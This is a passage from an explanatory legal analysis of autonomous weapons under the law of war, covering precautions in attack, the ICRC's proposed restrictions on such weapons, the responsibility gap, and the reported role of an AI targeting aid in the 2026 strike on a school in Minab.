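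According to the ICRC, a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not fulfil this duty by itself. A commander also cannot justify omitting a feasible precaution by saying that the chosen weapon does not allow it. If version A of the munition would work in the area and its operator could see a family beside the radar, the commander may be legally obliged to use it instead of version B. If jamming makes version A impractical, the commander must still consider using other weapons, attacking at another time or not attacking. The duty therefore favours human approval where it is practicable but does not require it everywhere.

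#### Cancelling an attack

An attacker must call off or pause an attack, where feasible, once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive. This requires current information about the target and a working way to stop the attack. Testers can measure how reliably a stop command works, but an operator cannot learn from their results when to send it.

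The words "becomes apparent" may leave a loophole. If nobody watches version B after launch, a lawyer might argue that nothing became apparent and so the duty never arose. A military could then avoid the duty by choosing not to watch.

The ICRC closes this loophole by applying the duty to a weapon's design. It says users should be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If they cannot, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. This is the firmest legal basis for safe states. A 1907 Hague convention set a precedent by forbidding unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control.

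#### Investigating suspected violations

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and bring them before a court. Under customary law, states must also investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. Investigators need to know what the weapon did, what information people had and what they decided. Test results alone cannot supply this, because an investigator who knows that a weapon errs once in 1,000 attacks still cannot tell whether a particular strike was an error, or why.

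The duty to investigate is the strongest legal argument for traceability, but it does not expressly require a log. Investigators can use wreckage, radar tracks and witnesses, as the British board did after the Tornado was shot down. After an attack by version B under jamming, they might have no witnesses and only fragments of the munition. A lawyer could argue that a state that fields such a weapon without any surviving record makes itself unable to fulfill this duty. That argument is reasonable, but states that reject it can point out that ordinary shells keep no records either. The ICRC's position paper does not settle the point, because it leaves accountability aside.

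### Can an opaque weapon be lawful?

Some lawyers conclude from these duties that nobody may use a fully opaque weapon. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker must direct each attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
2. To do this, the attacker must be able to anticipate what the weapon will strike and with what effects.
3. If a weapon is fully opaque, nobody can understand, predict or explain what it will strike.
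4. Therefore, nobody can lawfully attack with a fully opaque weapon.

The ICRC makes essentially this argument and compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It distinguishes a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, which no state may use anywhere, from one that is indiscriminate only in certain circumstances. A recogniser whose errors are well understood in the desert but unknown in towns might be lawful in the desert. The ICRC considers weapons probably indiscriminate by nature if machine learning makes their effects impossible to anticipate, and it mentions complex swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways.

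The first premise is settled law, but the third is harder to apply because understanding, prediction and explanation are different abilities. Engineers may be able to predict how often a neural network will be wrong without being able to explain any single output.

It is unclear whether the ICRC would accept a weapon whose effects users can predict but not understand or explain. The summary of its paper proposes a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, which most naturally means weapons that fail on all three counts. The recommendations in the main text use "and" instead, so they could also cover a weapon that fails on only one. This stricter reading might exclude many weapons that use neural networks, while the looser one would exclude only weapons whose effects users cannot predict.

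#### The reply that people are opaque too

A common reply is that commanders cannot see how a soldier reaches a decision either. Soldiers do not always know why they fired, and the reasons they give afterwards may be sincere but wrong. Armies still rely on soldiers because of their training and past performance. On this view, reliable performance under known conditions should also be enough for a weapon. An attacker would still have to be able to predict the weapon's effects, but would not need an explanation to do so. CAPTOR, the deep-water mine described earlier, supports this view because its users could predict what it would attack from the sounds it responded to and the waters where they placed it.

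Salmanowitz reports that many experts, including some in the US defence department, do not consider autonomous weapons inherently unlawful as long as some uses might comply with the law.

One answer is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. Unlike a munition, they can refuse an unlawful order, answer questions afterwards and stand trial. But this does not show that a munition makes more mistakes, so the answer will mainly persuade people who already believe that the law requires human judgement as well as good results.

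Another answer is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from soldiers. Commanders know from experience that tired or frightened soldiers tend to see what they expect, but few people would anticipate an error like that of the detector that labelled a giraffe as a horse. Copies of the same recogniser also share the same weaknesses, unlike soldiers, who differ from one another.

The phrase "known conditions" is also hard to satisfy in war. Suppose the munition passes 2,995 trials without a failure, so testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent in the conditions they tested. If 10 per cent of the encounters on a mission fall outside those conditions, and the software is wrong in 20 per cent of these, the overall failure rate could be

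*0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209*

or about 2.1 per cent, some 21 times the tested limit. An enemy will try to create unfamiliar conditions with decoys and false signals. The ICRC argues that such deception, along with hacking and unforeseen interactions between weapons, makes autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Explanations can help because testers who know what the network relies on are better able to guess where it will fail.

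The ICRC also gives the example of a precision-guided munition, whose user has to know whether it steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can falsify the signals and smoke can block a laser. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon should understand its sensors, its target profile, its likely errors and how it reacts to deception. A commander could learn all this before a mission without being given a reason for every score.

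The opacity argument is therefore convincing against weapons whose effects nobody can predict. It also supports explaining a weapon's general behaviour to reviewers and commanders. It gives less support to a duty to explain each attack by version B, because nobody could act on the explanation before the strike. The operator of version A needs enough information to verify each target, but a clear image might provide it without any explanation from the software.

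### What a user must be able to foresee

The ICRC published its position in October 2025, and a 2026 edition adds a summary and editorial updates. In its view, each time an autonomous weapon selects and attacks something is a separate attack that began when a person activated the weapon. The advance assessment of every possible strike must include strikes caused by errors, tampering or enemy deception, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes on the ground.

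Nobody could do this for a weapon with no limits on its mission. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty with these restrictions:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A lorry that soldiers borrow for a day is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, and fleeing civilians may be driving similar lorries.
- Users must limit the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
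- No civilians or civilian objects may be present.
- People must be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, or the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself where necessary.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons cannot reliably recognise surrender. Even states disagree about what signals surrender. Some, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to negotiate.

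Version B would meet the restriction on targets because an air-defence radar is military by nature. It would fail the restriction on place whenever the search area contained a school or a family home, even if the commander reduced that area from 100 km² to 1 km². Version A would probably fall outside the proposed treaty because the ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

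#### States that consider existing law sufficient

Several military powers, including the United States and Russia, maintain that existing law is enough because it applies to every weapon regardless of its technology. It already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target, and legal reviews exist to identify them. The US Law of War Manual, as quoted by Salmanowitz, states that the law imposes obligations on "persons", not "on the weapons themselves", so the person who uses the weapon must comply. American delegates have argued at the UN talks that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian harm, a benefit that a broad ban might prevent.

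If these states are right, a commander's duty to foresee is more flexible. A court would judge whether the commander acted reasonably on the information available, not whether the mission met a fixed list of restrictions. A commander might then lawfully send version B over a thinly populated area if good tests and recent reconnaissance suggested a very low risk.

Commanders could also assess proportionality for an attack as a whole rather than for each strike. According to the ICRC, ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of the whole attack, and the US manual takes a similar approach. A commander who sent 20 munitions against an air-defence network could count the advantage of disabling the network, not just the value of each radar. The ICRC accepts this if the strikes form one concerted attack with defined limits.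 Otherwise, it wants the commander to assess the advantage of each strike separately.

The ICRC acknowledges that existing law does not answer every question and that states disagree about what it requires. Its opponents can therefore argue that some of the proposed restrictions would be new law. The ICRC sees the disagreement as a reason to agree on clearer rules. The history of landmines supports this view to some extent. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most decided that these were not enough for anti-personnel mines, which they banned in 1997. However, the mine ban followed widespread harm, while there is still little evidence about fully autonomous weapons.

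### The responsibility gap

Suppose version B attacks a weather radar and kills two technicians. The developers tested the software carefully, the reviewers approved it, and the commander followed every instruction and had no warning of the error. Nobody intended the deaths or could have foreseen them, and a court cannot punish the software. This is the responsibility gap, in which a wrongful attack harms people but no individual deserves the blame.

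The gap arises in criminal law because a war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk. Carelessness alone is usually not enough. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known about them. This rule does not fit version B, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

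| Who might be responsible | What an accuser generally has to prove | How records can help |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke the law of war | They show what the weapon did and which checks people omitted |
| Commander of version B | Intent and knowledge or, before some courts, recklessness | They show which warnings the commander received and which limits the commander chose |
| Operator of version A | The same state of mind as for the commander | They show what was on the screen and how long the operator had |
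| Developer or reviewer | A guilty state of mind and a sufficient link to the attack | They show known faults, test results and waivers |

Traceability can close the gap when the difficulty is finding out who knew what. Suppose that on the morning of the launch, the commander opened a test report in which the software gave 3 of 100 weather radars a score above 0.90. The commander also knew that the search area contained 20 such radars. If the munition examined all of them and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false identification would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. A prosecutor could use a record of this to argue that the commander knew of a substantial risk. Without it, the commander could claim that nobody had mentioned the problem.

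But a log cannot prove intent or knowledge that nobody had. If testers never tried the software on weather radars, a complete record would support the commander's claim of ignorance. Investigators could trace the omission to the person who planned the tests, but that person may have been careless without committing a crime.

Salmanowitz argues that studying a system's explanations in simulation would also make accountability less arbitrary, because investigators could trace a later failure to the people who chose to delegate the task after studying them. But blaming those people would be unfair if the simulation had shown no sign of the fault. The operator of version A, who is identified in the log, could be blamed just as unfairly.

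The gap is smaller for obviously opaque weapons, because a commander who launches one knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is aware of a risk and may be reckless. The hardest cases involve weapons that seemed predictable and turned out not to be. These cases are not unique to AI. The military did not charge anyone over the Tornado, for example.

A rule that punishes people for what they knew can encourage them not to ask. Records counter this if they include available warnings that nobody opened.

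A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must make reparation for their violations, even if no guilty individual is found and generally whether or not anyone intended them. But if a commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that the attack did not break the law, so the state would owe nothing, though it could still choose to compensate the victims' families. A log could help the families prove that someone skipped a feasible check, if the state lets them see it.

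### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission concluded that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but failed to verify it adequately. It considered this "more than mere negligence" because the United States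 knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report.

The claims about AI come mainly from a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with unnamed current and former officials. The officials said Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid made by Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

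This was not an attack by a fully autonomous weapon. The head of Central Command said that humans kept final authority over targets, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the failure was closer to automation bias, because staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that somebody or something had checked the intelligence.

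Their account also describes a failure of precautions. The order for a massive opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to reduce much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to Zee News, no member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which the department had cut, reviewed the site.

The school's site had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images showed completed walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and markings for children's games. NDTV reports that some US analysts noted changes at the site in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Investigators could trace the notes years later, but the people preparing the strike may never have seen them. A targeting aid that displayed the date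 of the evidence behind each target might have prompted someone to recheck the site.

The mission's finding of recklessness concerns the United States as a state. To convict an individual, a court would have to find proof beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew of the risk, which is a higher standard than the mission's "reasonable grounds to believe". An analyst who noticed the changes may have had no part in the attack, and an officer who approved it may have seen only the old classification. The Pentagon's records could show which officials knew what.

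The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, said top officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still ongoing, so the 30 days would not have started even if the provision had been law.
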